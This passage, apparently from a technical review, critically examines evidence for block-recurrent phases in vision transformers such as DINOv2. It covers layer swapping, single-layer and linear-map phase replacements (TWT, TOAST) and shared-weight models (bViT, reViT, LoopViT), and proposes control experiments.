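Stochastic depth also cannot directly explain the phases of DINOv2 ViT-B. Oquab and colleagues trained their largest DINOv2 model with stochastic depth, but turned it off when they used that model to train the smaller ones, including ViT-B. ViT-B might still inherit some of the effect by learning to match the larger model's features.

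### Overtraining

In another CIFAR-100 run, Jacobs and colleagues reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that the teacher would overfit. They saved checkpoints and trained a surrogate on each. Training and validation accuracy began to diverge at around step 10,000. Reconstruction quality was high before that point, but afterwards the surrogates reproduced the CLS token less well and classification accuracy fell.

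Together with the results from untrained networks, this suggests that training mostly preserves a property the network starts with, and that overfitting damages it. Jacobs and colleagues therefore associate block recurrence with properly regularised networks. That is plausible, but the run changes several things at once. Late checkpoints have had more training than early ones, and weak weight decay lets their weights grow. If a teacher memorises individual images, its CLS token may also be harder for a student to predict, whether or not the student shares weights.

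A student with twelve separate blocks, trained in the same way on the same checkpoints, would test whether overfitting makes the teacher harder to copy in general. If it does, this student's score should fall as much as Raptor's. A larger fall for Raptor would show that sharing weights reduced the score more than before. The same control would be useful for the untrained and stochastic-depth teachers. A second teacher, trained for as many steps with normal weight decay, would separate the effect of overfitting from that of training length.

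### Swapping layers in DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues swapped up to three layers of DINOv2 ViT-B without retraining and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. They infer that layers are functionally interchangeable only within a phase, because swaps within a phase preserved accuracy and swaps between phases did not.

Distance between layers is a confound, because layers in the same phase are also closer together. With the phases 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, two layers from the same phase are 2.4 layers apart on average, and two from different phases are 5.5 apart. Even in a network that changed gradually with depth and had no phases, nearby layers would be better substitutes for each other than distant ones.

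The two kinds of swap also tend to replace layers in different parts of the network. If every possible single replacement is equally likely, 84% of same-phase swaps replace one of the first seven layers, compared with 43% of cross-phase swaps. The results could therefore partly reflect how sensitive the late layers are to any change.

Both problems are removed by comparing two replacements for the same layer that are equally far from it but on opposite sides of a boundary. There are four such comparisons at a distance of one layer.

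| Layer replaced | Replacement from the same phase | Replacement from another phase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 11 | 12 | 10 |

The same-phase replacement comes from an earlier layer in two rows and a later one in the other two, so a general advantage for earlier or later layers would tend to cancel out. Distances of two and three layers give seven more comparisons. If phases matter, the same-phase replacement should do clearly less harm in most of them. The analyst can use layers in the middle of a phase to estimate how large a difference to expect by chance, for example by replacing layer 4 with layer 3 and then with layer 5.

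A twelve-layer network has only 132 possible single replacements, so it is practical to test them all. Doing so on the 50,000 validation images takes about as many forward passes as going through the ImageNet training set five times.

A late layer moved to an early position may also fail because its update is too large. Layer normalisation keeps the layer's output at roughly its usual size, so where updates grow with depth, the update could swamp the shorter early state even if its direction were right. Rescaling each replacement's update to the average length of the original layer's update would distinguish an update of the wrong size from a layer that performs the wrong operation.

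The deletion control matters here too, because harmless swaps are also consistent with Tomar and colleagues' proposal that one ordinary layer can do the work of a whole phase. In that case, most of the layers in the phase might be dispensable.

### Reordering and repeating layers

Experiments on language models show that layers can tolerate rearrangement even if they do different things. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) skipped, reordered and repeated layers of pretrained models such as Llama 2 and BERT without retraining them. The middle layers had similar states, and performance declined gradually as the researchers skipped more of them or ran them in reverse or random order, although mathematical and reasoning tasks were more sensitive to order than others. Changing the first or last layers hurt performance much more.

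Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, even more than skipping them. If the layers had been identical, repeating one would have done no damage. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions.

This does not directly contradict the DINOv2 result. Jacobs and colleagues replaced at most three of twelve layers, whereas the damage in the language models came from repeating one layer many times. The equivalent test for DINOv2 would replace layers 1 to 7 with copies of layer 4, then compare the accuracy with that of two other networks, one that runs the seven layers in random order and one that skips most of them. Identical layers could be repeated or reordered without losing accuracy. If the layers instead make different but nearly independent contributions, reordering them could preserve accuracy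 even though replacing them all with copies of one would reduce it.

If repeating a layer fails, that would count against the claim that DINOv2's own layers are interchangeable, but the block-recurrent hypothesis could still hold. Layer 4 learned to process only the states that reach it in the original network, while a shared block learns from all the states in its phase and can respond differently to each.

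## Replacing a whole phase with a single layer or a linear map

Tomar and colleagues replace each phase of a vision transformer with one ordinary layer that runs once, instead of a repeated block. With six such layers, the model is about as accurate on ImageNet as a six-block Raptor and uses half the computation. They conclude that weight sharing is only one way to compress a phase, not the mechanism that produced the phase.

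### The flat-region explanation

The earlier example of independent updates showed that a run of small updates is enough to produce a block in the similarity matrix, whatever each layer adds. Tomar and colleagues picture the states in a phase as crossing a flat region of representation space in small, uneven steps. In their view, the phase performs one operation that training happened to spread over several layers, and the intermediate states have no role of their own.

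Work on language models supports the first part of this argument. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the variance in a layer's output a linear map of its input can explain. The average score was about 0.99, partly because each layer adds so little to the state. When they tried to predict only what the layer had added to its input, the score fell considerably.

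They also trained small language models with a penalty that pushes the states of neighbouring layers to point in more similar directions. The layers' additions to the state became less linear, and the larger model's average benchmark score rose from 43.3 to 46.1. High similarity between states therefore does not by itself show that the intermediate layers contribute little.

The "functional redundancy" that Tomar and colleagues measure cannot settle this either, because it is a form of state similarity. They also describe redundant layers as implementing very similar transformations, which is close to what recurrence means. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because the flat-region explanation allows the layers to be unrelated.

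A more basic difficulty is that a single step can often replace a phase whether or not the phase is recurrent. Applying the rule $x \to 0.5x + 1$ three times gives $0.125x + 1.75$, so one linear step gives the same result as three repeated ones. If three layers instead add three unrelated fixed vectors, one step that adds their sum also reproduces the result. A shared block can imitate this second phase too, as the earlier example with twelve perpendicular vectors showed. Successfully replacing a phase with a single step or a shared block therefore doesn't by itself show whether the phase is recurrent.

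A single layer should fail to replace a phase when one exchange between tokens depends on the result of another. Suppose the first attention step marks each patch with the object it belongs to, and the second averages over all patches with the same mark. The second step's attention weights depend on the first step's output, so one attention step generally cannot do both.

### How Transformer-Within-Transformer works

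Tomar and colleagues call their method Transformer-Within-Transformer (TWT). After dividing the layers into phases with a distance threshold, they look for a good starting point for each replacement layer. For a phase from layer $s$ to layer $e$, the candidates $\mathcal{C}$ are the phase's own layers and one more layer whose weights are their average. Each candidate receives the teacher's state before the phase, and the one whose output comes closest to the state at the end of the phase wins:

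$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_x \big\| g(f_{s-1}(x)) - f_e(x) \big\|^2.$$

This "auditioning" gives training a head start, though not always a better final model. In the histopathology ablation, starting from the best candidate beat starting from the worst in 22 of 32 comparisons. The audition errors could also be evidence that an existing layer already performs part of the fused operation. This would be the case if the layer, run once without further training, got much closer to the end of the phase than a copy of the input does.

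The chosen layers then form a student with one layer per phase, and all of them train together in a single stage. Each receives the previous student layer's output. The loss compares student and teacher at the end of every phase and on the final features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \omega_j(\tau)\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat h_j, f_{e_j}) + \omega_{K+1}(\tau)\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat F, F).$$

Here $\hat h_j$ is the student's state after its layer $j$, $\hat F$ and $F$ are the student's and teacher's final features, respectively, and $\tau$ is the fraction of training completed. The weights $\omega$ rise smoothly from 0 to 1, sooner for early phases than for late ones, so the student learns the early phases first.

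On natural images, the student also learns scales for its updates to handle the growth of state norms in the teacher. Tomar and colleagues found that a single number is usually enough. This fits the suggestion that Raptor's depth scaling mainly corrects norms, but the evidence is indirect because each fused layer has its own weights, whereas a shared block has to serve several steps.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

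Tomar and colleagues trained every method for eight epochs on three Base-size models. In this comparison, the WDPruning baseline (Yu and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the first five or six layers and trains the remaining network to imitate the full one. GFLOPs are billions of arithmetic operations per image, given here for DINOv2.

| Network | GFLOPs | DINOv2 (%) | DeiT III (%) | DINOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
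| Original, 12 layers | 23.42 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Raptor, 6 blocks | 23.42 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| TWT, 6 layers | 11.71 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| First 6 layers only | 11.72 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| Raptor, 5 blocks | 23.42 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| TWT, 5 layers | 9.76 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| First 5 layers only | 9.77 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 83.3 |

With six phases, TWT and Raptor perform almost equally well. TWT leads by 0.2 points on DINOv2, which is about the size of the variation that Jacobs and colleagues found between training runs of Raptor, and Raptor is slightly ahead on the other two models. With five phases, Raptor leads by a full point on DINOv2. Of the five-layer models, only DeiT III stays within about one point of the original. DINOv2 loses 2.2 points and DINOv3 loses 1.8, although Tomar and colleagues write that the five-layer models stay within about one point.

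The students that use only the first layers ignore the phases, yet with five layers they match TWT to within 0.1 points. They have about six million more parameters, which may help a little. Even so, a five-layer student does not need to follow the teacher's phases to reach this accuracy, so reaching it is weak evidence that the phases are natural units of computation. With six layers, the phases do seem to help on DINOv2, by 0.7 points.

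The comparison also provides little evidence about the claim that two or three blocks are enough. With six phases in a twelve-layer network, a block runs twice on average. If a phase contains only one layer, as two of the six phases do in the histopathology model H0-mini, Raptor and TWT both replace it with a single layer that runs once. The readings make different predictions mainly for long phases, such as the seven-layer first phase of DINOv2, and a six-way split is unlikely to leave any phase that long.

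Going from six phases to five makes the phases slightly longer, and on DINOv2 the advantage shifts from TWT to Raptor. Raptor's published 83.0% with three blocks is also higher than TWT's 82.4% with five layers. Both results are weak evidence that repeated steps help, because Jacobs and colleagues trained Raptor for five times as many epochs, and going from six phases to five hardly changes the gap on DeiT III or DINOv3.

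Tomar and colleagues' Raptor baseline may also differ from the original, because their formula for it doesn't constrain the states inside each phase. A baseline trained that way could score well on ImageNet without satisfying the block-recurrent hypothesis.

### Segmentation

Both surrogates lose more on ADE20k than on ImageNet.

| Network | DINOv2 mIoU (%) | DINOv3 mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.3 | 54.9 |
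| Raptor, 6 blocks | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| TWT, 6 layers | 42.9 | 47.4 |

The extra loss of 1.3 and 1.7 points for TWT suggests that a single layer cannot fully replace the intermediate steps. Tomar and colleagues accept this and recommend less aggressive compression for dense tasks. The extra loss does not show that the steps repeat one operation, because Raptor also performs twice as much computation as TWT, and six pairs of different layers might have done even better.

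Raptor shows about three quarters of TWT's loss, although it skips no steps. Most of the loss must therefore come from something the two students share, such as having fewer weights or being trained on ImageNet photographs.

### Histopathology with three to five layers

Only the histopathology experiments go down to three phases. The models H0-mini and Hibou-B turn small tiles of a microscope slide into vectors, and a second network, the aggregator, combines these vectors into a prediction for the whole slide. In PANDA and TCGA-PRAD, the task is to grade prostate cancer. Grading is scored by weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the true grades and penalises large errors most; 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the CAMELYON tests, the task is to detect breast cancer in a lymph node. The table gives the results for Hibou-B with ABMIL, one of the two aggregators.

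| Version of Hibou-B | PANDA (kappa) | TCGA-PRAD (kappa) | CAMELYON17 (%) | CAMELYON16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 layers | 93.7 | 66.3 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 93.6 | 66.5 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| TWT, 3 layers | 93.3 | 65.5 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| First 3 layers only | 93.0 | 64.7 | 88.1 | 65.5 |
| 12 layers without attention | 86.5 | 51.0 | 90.5 | 83.9 |

Three layers that run once each come close to the original on three tests and beat it on the fourth, using about a quarter of the computation. This result is the best evidence for the single-operation reading. Raptor beats TWT on three of the four tests by 0.3 to 2.0, and the same is true with the other aggregator.

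The tests are not very demanding, however. The last row of the table is a baseline from which Tomar and colleagues removed attention layers. It has 28.4 million fewer parameters than the original, which is the number in all twelve attention layers, so its patches never exchange information. It still matches the original on CAMELYON17. Matching the original on such a test therefore cannot show whether a phase needs one round of attention or several.

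Compressed models sometimes beat the originals. With ABMIL, H0-mini with five fused layers gains 2.1 points on CAMELYON17 and 0.9 on TCGA-PRAD. Tomar and colleagues attribute such gains to removing intermediate layers that accumulate irrelevant variation. But removing steps cannot be the general explanation, because every compressed version of H0-mini beats the original on CAMELYON17 with ABMIL, including the version without attention and Raptor, which keeps all the steps.

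As geometric evidence, they also estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a set of points varies locally, from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. At the six phase boundaries of H0-mini, the estimate is 8 to 19 lower for the student than for the teacher, and its spread over seeds and image augmentations is 38 to 50% smaller. They interpret the smaller spread as lower sensitivity to augmentation. However, the percentages describe the spread of the dimension estimates, not how far the tokens move when the image changes. A small student trained on squared error also tends to predict averages, which would lower its variability regardless of what the teacher's layers did. The reduction in spread does not appear on DINOv2.

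### Linear maps in place of layers

A linear map is a still simpler substitute, because it has no attention and no nonlinearity. *TOAST* (Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) replaces a run of layers with one matrix $T$, fitted by least squares to approximate the states after the run from the states before it. Every token uses the same matrix, 500 images are enough to fit it, and the rest of the network is unchanged. Tomar and colleagues argue that such maps are too limited to replace a phase, but do not include TOAST among their baselines.

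The results below are for DINOv2 ViT-B on ImageNet, with layers counted from 1. Cannistraci and colleagues train a new classifier for only five epochs after each change, which is probably why the unmodified network scores just 74.5%.

| Layers replaced | Skipped (%) | Linear map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| 7 | 28.8 | 73.0 |
| 2 and 4 (two maps) | 13.3 | 70.8 |
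| 2, 4 and 6 (three maps) | 7.0 | 61.0 |
| 2 to 5 (one map) | 3.6 | 27.7 |

Jacobs and colleagues swapped layers without a deletion control, which the column for skipped layers provides. Skipping layer 7 alone lowers the score by 46 points, and skipping layers 2 and 4 lowers it by 61. The model needs these layers, so if a neighbour from the same phase can replace one with little loss, that neighbour must supply something that later layers need. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because TOAST retrains the classifier and uses the version of DINOv2 without register tokens.

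The neighbouring layer may still supply something simple. One fixed matrix repairs nearly all the damage from a missing layer, so later layers may depend mostly on a rescaling or mixing of features that is the same for every token. A sharper swap test would therefore compare each neighbour with a linear map. When three layers are replaced, the linear maps still leave a loss of 13.5 points, so a neighbouring layer could do better.

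The loss grows quickly when the replaced layers are consecutive. A matrix that acts on each token separately cannot move information between patches, so when one map replaces layers 2 to 5, the tokens exchange no information for four layers. With three separate maps, an intact layer follows each one and can mix the tokens again. The four layers lie inside the first phase that max-cut finds in the register version, so a phase can have similar states without being close to linear as a whole.

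Adding nonlinearity without attention does not seem to help. ViT-L has 24 layers and an accuracy of 78.6%. Skipping its last six layers lowers accuracy to 66.8%, and replacing them with a linear map lowers it to 66.9%. Replacing them with a small feed-forward network applied to each token gives 57.6%, or 65.0% with a residual connection. Cannistraci and colleagues trained the feed-forward networks for only 300 steps on 500 images, so better training might change the result.

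In segmentation with DINOv2, the effect of replacing one layer with a linear map changes at layer 9, close to the expected depth and one layer after the second phase starts. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 8 leaves the mIoU at 0.29, the same as the original to two decimals. Replacing layer 9 lowers it to 0.26, and replacing any one of layers 10 to 12 gives between 0.27 and 0.28. The pattern differs in other models. In DeiT, for example, the early layers are the hardest to replace.

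Cannistraci and colleagues use 50 images to rank pairs of layers by how well a linear map predicts one layer's CLS token from the other's. A 768-by-768 matrix can fit 50 generic vectors perfectly whatever the layers do, so using linear fits to find phases requires measuring the error on separate images or regularising the fit.

### Removing only the attention

In *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024) removed attention layers from DeiT-B and kept all twelve feed-forward networks. They use a selection rule, NOSE, to look for the set of attention layers whose removal least changes the estimated information content of the final layer. During 300 epochs of training, they fade the output of each chosen attention layer to zero and replace it with the layer's input. Tomar and colleagues describe the method as free of retraining, which is true of TOAST but not of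 NOSE.

Accuracy stays at 81.8% with five of the twelve attention layers removed, then falls to 81.5% after six, 79.4% after eight and 72.8% after ten. The position of the removed layers also matters. The rule picks layers 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, which leaves attention in between. Removing the first six instead gives 79.8%. With seven layers removed, accuracy is 77.6% for the first seven and 81.0% for the spread-out choice.

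Classification thus doesn't need attention in every layer, but accuracy drops when long stretches of layers lack it, much as in TOAST. Segmentation is again more sensitive. With five attention layers removed, the ImageNet-trained model loses nothing on ImageNet but drops 0.8 points on ADE20k, from 47.0 to 46.2. With six removed, it drops 1.4 points. Together with TWT's ADE20k results, this suggests that patch tokens likely benefit from exchanging information several times within a phase. This is evidence against treating the intermediate states as mere steps toward the phase's final state, but each exchange could still do something different.

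Retraining limits what we can learn about the original from any of these networks. When Lin and colleagues switched off the five chosen attention layers without retraining, accuracy was 67.3%, so the other layers must have learned to compensate during training. Fine-tuning has a similar effect when one linear map replaces layers 2 to 5 of DINOv2. Cannistraci and colleagues got 62.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they trained only a new classifier and 89.5% when they fine-tuned the whole network, compared with 92.9% for the fine-tuned original. Raptor and TWT are both subject to a general risk that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes as a problem of proxy fidelity: two networks can give the same output by different internal algorithms, so a mechanism found in a stand-in may not exist in the original.

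### An experiment that would separate the readings

A fair test would fit several surrogates to the same two or three long phases of DINOv2 ViT-B, using the schedules (7, 5) and (7, 3, 2). Four kinds of surrogate are enough to separate the effects of repetition, number of steps and computation. The four for the seven-layer phase are listed below, with computation measured in ordinary layers.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Steps | Computation |
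|---|---|---|---|
| One shared block, repeated | 7.1 million | 7 | 7 |
| One layer, run once | 7.1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Seven different thin layers | 7.1 million | 7 | about 1 |
| Seven different full layers | about 50 million | 7 | 7 |

The thin layers keep the state at 768 numbers but have a seventh of the usual width inside attention and the feed-forward network. They match the single layer in parameters and computation, so clearly better results from them would show that the number of steps matters. The full layers match the shared block in steps and computation, so the gap between those two shows how much performance is lost by sharing weights. It should be small if the recurrent reading is right. All four need the same images, epochs and starting layer, and one learned scale per step so that norm growth does not determine the result.

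If the loss covers only the end of each phase, the intermediate states give a further test, because the shared block is never trained on the teacher's states inside the phase. If it still passes close to them, and closer than the thin layers do, this would be good evidence that the teacher takes similar steps. The single layer can supply a baseline, since adding one seventh, two sevenths and so on of its update to its input gives a straight path through the phase. If the intermediate states are only points on a flat region, the shared block should not predict them much better than this path does.

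A failure would be less informative than a success, because different steps can lead to the same end state. For example, turning by 10 degrees twice and turning by 190 degrees twice lead to the same direction. It is therefore worth training the three multi-step surrogates a second time with a loss at every layer, and reporting the error relative to the teacher's movement separately for CLS, register and patch tokens. Repeating the fits on an untrained network would show how much of any success comes from the architecture.

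The next test should use images unlike those the surrogates were trained on, such as whole scenes, drawings and microscope slides. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect differences there, because its simplified models behaved like the originals on familiar data but were less faithful on unfamiliar data, such as programming languages absent from training. The full layers again serve as the control, since any copy may get worse on new images. If the shared block's error grows no faster than the full layers' error while the single layer's error grows much faster, repetition captures something about the teacher that the single layer misses.

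The most direct test is to replace some of the teacher's patch tokens in the middle of a phase, after layer 4, with those from a second image, and to make the same replacement in the surrogate after its fourth step. If the surrogate's fourth state plays the same role as the teacher's, the two should change in the same way by the end of the phase. The single layer has no fourth state, so this test applies only to the other three surrogates. To pass, the shared block has to match the teacher's response about as well as the seven full layers do.

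## Training vision transformers with shared weights from the start

A surrogate such as Raptor has to imitate a particular teacher. Other researchers instead train a network on labelled images with its layers sharing weights from the start. If this network classifies as well as an ordinary one of the same width and depth, that level of accuracy doesn't require separate weights for each layer.

Good accuracy in a vision transformer trained with shared weights is not evidence that ordinary networks learn to repeat a computation, and the same is true of Liao and Poggio's shared-weight ResNets. Similarity matrices don't settle the question either. Bulat and colleagues computed CKA between the steps of a transformer with one shared block and found the same broad pattern as in DINOv2, where similarity is high between neighbouring steps and falls with distance.

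### Earlier models with partly shared weights

Early work on weight sharing aimed mainly at smaller models, and it usually kept some parts specific to each layer. *Sliced Recursive Transformer* (Shen, Liu and Xing, 2021) ran each of the twelve layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, twice in a row. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.2% to 74.0% with no new parameters, at about twice the computation. A third pass brought it to 74.1%, and a fourth lowered it to 73.6%. Shen and colleagues suspected that simply repeating a layer makes it drift towards copying its input, so their full model adds a small unshared layer after each pass.

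In *MiniViT*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022) shared weights between neighbouring pairs of layers. In DeiT-S this lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 78.3%, and the gradients became larger and more uneven across layers. They blamed strictly identical weights, particularly in layer normalisation. Giving each layer its own normalisation and a small transformation of its attention raised accuracy to 79.3%.

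They also shared one set of the large weights across all twelve layers of DeiT-B and trained the model to imitate a convolutional network. It reached 79.8% accuracy with 9 million parameters, compared with 81.8% for the original, which was trained without a teacher. DeiT-B trained with a teacher reaches 83.4%, so sharing probably lowered accuracy by closer to 3.6 points than to 2.

Layer-specific parts are still common. *LoopDVR* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts pretrained object detectors into models with shared blocks, but it adds a small adapter after every pass and leaves the last layer of the image encoder unshared. This removes about 28% of the parameters at similar accuracy.

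Visual puzzles seem a natural use for repeated computation. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few coloured grids before and after some hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Shu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopViT*, repeat a small stack of layers $M$ and add a learned vector $e_t$ at each step:

$$z_{t+1} = M(z_t + e_t).$$

Shu and colleagues also fine-tune the weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. With 18 million parameters, their model solves 65.8% of ARC-AGI-1, against 54.5% for a feed-forward vision transformer of the same size. A version with 3.8 million parameters solves 60.1%. However, the models differ in more than looping, because the repeated layers also contain convolutions, which improved accuracy at every stack size tried. The ablation gives cleaner evidence for looping. Accuracy rose steeply when the same two-layer stack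 ran six times instead of once, although this took six times the computation.

The model stops early when its predicted colours become nearly certain. In one analysis, it was right on 83.3% of the puzzles where it stopped at step 5 and on 45.8% of those that took eight steps. Shu and colleagues interpret stopping as arrival at a stable attractor. A confident prediction does not establish this, because the state can keep changing while the predicted colours stay the same.

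### One block for the whole network

bViT, the model of Byra and colleagues, is the simplest case. One ordinary transformer block runs 12 times in the Small and Base sizes and 24 times in Large, without a step number. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs, alongside ordinary networks with the same recipe and the same computation per image.

| Size | Width | Separate layers (%) | One shared block (%) | Gap (points) | Parameters, separate and shared (millions) |
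|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 384 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 10.1 | 22.0 and 2.5 |
| B | 768 | 78.9 | 77.9 | 1.0 | 86.6 and 8.6 |
| L | 1,024 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 0.3 | 304.3 and 14.6 |

The gap at Large size is no bigger than the reported variation in either score. At Small size, sharing lowers accuracy by ten points. Repeating the block for 18 steps instead of 12 hardly changed accuracy, and neither did raising the number of attention heads from 6 to 48. Accuracy rose steadily as Byra and colleagues widened the tokens from 384 to 768 numbers.

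They conclude that width is important to whether sharing works. But doubling the width also roughly quadruples the block's parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shared block needs a larger state or more weights. The gap narrows partly because the ordinary network barely improves with this recipe. Going from Small to Base adds 9.8 points to the shared network and only 0.7 to the ordinary one.

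Adding a few more blocks also closes the gap. At a width of 384 and twelve steps in total, accuracy depends on the number of different blocks as follows:

| Different blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 68.1 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 |

Six blocks, each applied twice, perform as well as twelve separate blocks, so even a narrow network can do without half of its depth-specific weights.

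Whether sharing weights is worthwhile depends on whether models are compared at equal parameter count or equal computation. With about 8.7 million parameters, Byra and colleagues got 77.9% accuracy from one wide block run twelve times and 74.7% from twelve separate layers of width 240, but the wide model needs roughly nine times the computation. Gruszczynski and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-100, where separate layers were more accurate at equal computation and a shared block at equal parameter count. Training their shared block for 60 steps instead of 12 raised accuracy from 65.8% to 68.2%, and beyond 60 steps it slowly fell.

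### A mixture of stored feed-forward networks

reViT, from Bulat and colleagues, shares everything across steps except the feed-forward weights, which are a depth-dependent mixture of $E$ stored sets, called experts. In full, for step $t = 0, \dots, L-1$,

$$s_t = \frac{t}{L-1}, \qquad g_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\psi(s_t)\big), \qquad \bar W_{i,t} = \sum_{e=1}^{E} g_{t,e}\, W_i^e \quad (i = 1, 2),$$

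$$\mathrm{FFN}_t(u) = \bar W_{2,t}\,\mathrm{GELU}(\bar W_{1,t}\,u + \bar b_{1,t}) + \bar b_{2,t}.$$

The router $\psi$ is a small network with 16 hidden units that turns the relative depth $s_t$ into one score per expert. The softmax turns these scores into positive coefficients that sum to 1. The model uses the coefficients to average the experts' weights and biases $b$ before applying them, so each step runs only one feed-forward network, however many the model stores. GELU is a standard nonlinearity.

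Bulat and colleagues trained the models below with a 300-epoch version of the DeiT III recipe. The comparison includes the four-block Raptor architecture, trained here on labels without a teacher.

| Network | S (%) | B (%) | L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, separate layers | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Raptor, $k=4$ | 78.0 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| reViT, $E=1$ | 70.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| reViT, $E=2$ | 74.2 | 81.9 | 83.0 |
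| reViT, $E=4$ | 78.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| reViT, $E=8$ | 80.2 | 83.2 | 84.0 |

With one expert ($E=1$), the model is a plain shared block. At Base and Large size, a second expert recovers most of the accuracy lost by sharing weights. With eight experts, the model matches or beats DeiT III at Small and Base size. It reaches this accuracy without separate attention and normalisation weights at each depth, so the separate normalisation in MiniViT is not always necessary.

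The Raptor row is closer to what the block-recurrent hypothesis describes. Its parameter counts at Base and Large size (29.9 and 52.4 million) match four plain blocks without depth scaling, which would add about 0.2 million parameters. If the model does lack depth scaling, each block receives only the current state, and four such blocks are as accurate as twelve separate layers at Base size.

In the Small model, eight experts raise accuracy by 9.6 points while each token stays at 384 numbers, so the shared block is limited mainly by having too few weights, not by its narrow state.

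Those extra weights could help because they differ between steps or simply because there are more of them. Bulat and colleagues compared their depth-based router with one adapted from an earlier method, SMEAR. The SMEAR-based router chooses the mixture from the image features and receives no step number, so the update rule is autonomous. At Small size with four experts, it reached 77.7%, compared with 78.2% for the depth-based router and 70.6% for a single feed-forward network. The block can therefore achieve nearly all the gain without receiving the step number.

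Sending each token to particular experts, or averaging the experts' outputs, did no better than the single network with the same amount of computation. Adding a separate low-rank correction to the shared weights at every step gave 77.6%.

Wider models also use less of the variety available across the experts. Bulat and colleagues measured the effective rank of the mixed weights across depth, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. With eight experts, it was 7.3 for the twelve steps of the Small model and only 4.0 for the 24 steps of the Large one. Consistent with this, going from four experts to eight adds 2.0 points at Small size and 0.2 at Large.

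### Why the two single-block results disagree

bViT and reViT with $E=1$ are nearly the same network, yet the two studies give very different costs for sharing at Base size.

| | Byra and colleagues (%) | Bulat and colleagues (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 78.9 | 82.8 | +3.9 |
| One shared block | 77.9 | 76.4 | −1.5 |
| Cost of sharing (points) | 1.0 | 6.4 | +5.4 |

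The studies disagree mostly because the DeiT III recipe greatly improves the ordinary networks, while the shared block does slightly worse with it. The pattern is the same at Large size, where sharing weights lowers accuracy by 0.3 points in one study and 5.8 in the other. At Small size the studies agree, with drops of 10.1 and 9.3 points.

One likely reason is regularisation. A network with 87 or 304 million parameters can overfit ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and the DeiT III recipe was designed to prevent this. The small improvement from ViT-S to ViT-B in bViT's comparison suggests that its ordinary networks were undertrained or under-regularised. A shared block has far fewer weights and probably gains less from regularisation, so a weak recipe would understate how much accuracy is lost by sharing weights.

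The learning rate may matter too. Byra and colleagues used a base rate of 0.0005 with 30 epochs of warm-up, while Bulat and colleagues used 0.003 with five epochs, though their batches were twice as large. Changing a shared weight changes all twelve steps at once, so a rate that suits separate layers can be too high for a shared block. The unstable gradients in MiniViT also suggest this.

Stochastic depth could widen the gap. Byra and colleagues left it out. The original DeiT III recipe includes it, with skip rates that increase with model size, but Bulat and colleagues don't list a rate among their settings. If they kept it, it would have helped the larger ordinary networks and may have hurt the shared block. Each layer in an ordinary network has its own weights even when the previous layer is skipped, but a shared block without a step number has only the state to indicate how far the computation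 has gone. Skipping steps also makes the number of passes unpredictable.

Another experiment by Bulat and colleagues suggests that this harm can be large. They trained two versions of reViT to copy DINOv2 while skipping 30% of the steps. The version whose router sees only image features scored about 35.6 mIoU on ADE20k with all twelve steps, compared with 44.3 for a similar model trained without skipping. The version with the depth-based router scored 44.4, almost the same as its 44.6 without skipping. That router recalculates the relative depth from the number of steps that run, so it always has information that the other version lacks.

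This explanation also fits the agreement at Small size, where the original recipe skips few layers or none. It remains a guess until someone trains both architectures with both recipes, with and without stochastic depth, and tunes the learning rate for each. Using a single block at Base size could lower accuracy by between about one and six points. It is more certain that four blocks are enough at that size, because that result holds against the stronger baseline.

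### Copying DINOv2 from its final features

Bulat and colleagues also trained reViT to copy DINOv2 ViT-B. Their loss compares only the final tokens of student and teacher, while Raptor's covers every layer. The scores below come from linear probes on the frozen features.

| Network | ImageNet-1k accuracy (%) | ADE20k mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| reViT, $E=1$ | 79.4 | 39.7 |
| reViT, $E=2$ | 82.2 | 43.0 |
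| reViT, $E=4$ | 83.5 | 44.6 |
| reViT, $E=8$ | 83.9 | 45.8 |
| Raptor, $k=4$ | 83.2 | 43.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9 | 44.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5 | 47.5 |

The first row gives a score for a strictly autonomous copy of DINOv2, a result that Jacobs and colleagues don't report for a finished Raptor. One block with no step number keeps 94% of the teacher's ImageNet accuracy but performs worse than ViT-S on both tasks. With eight experts, the copy beats ViT-S on both.

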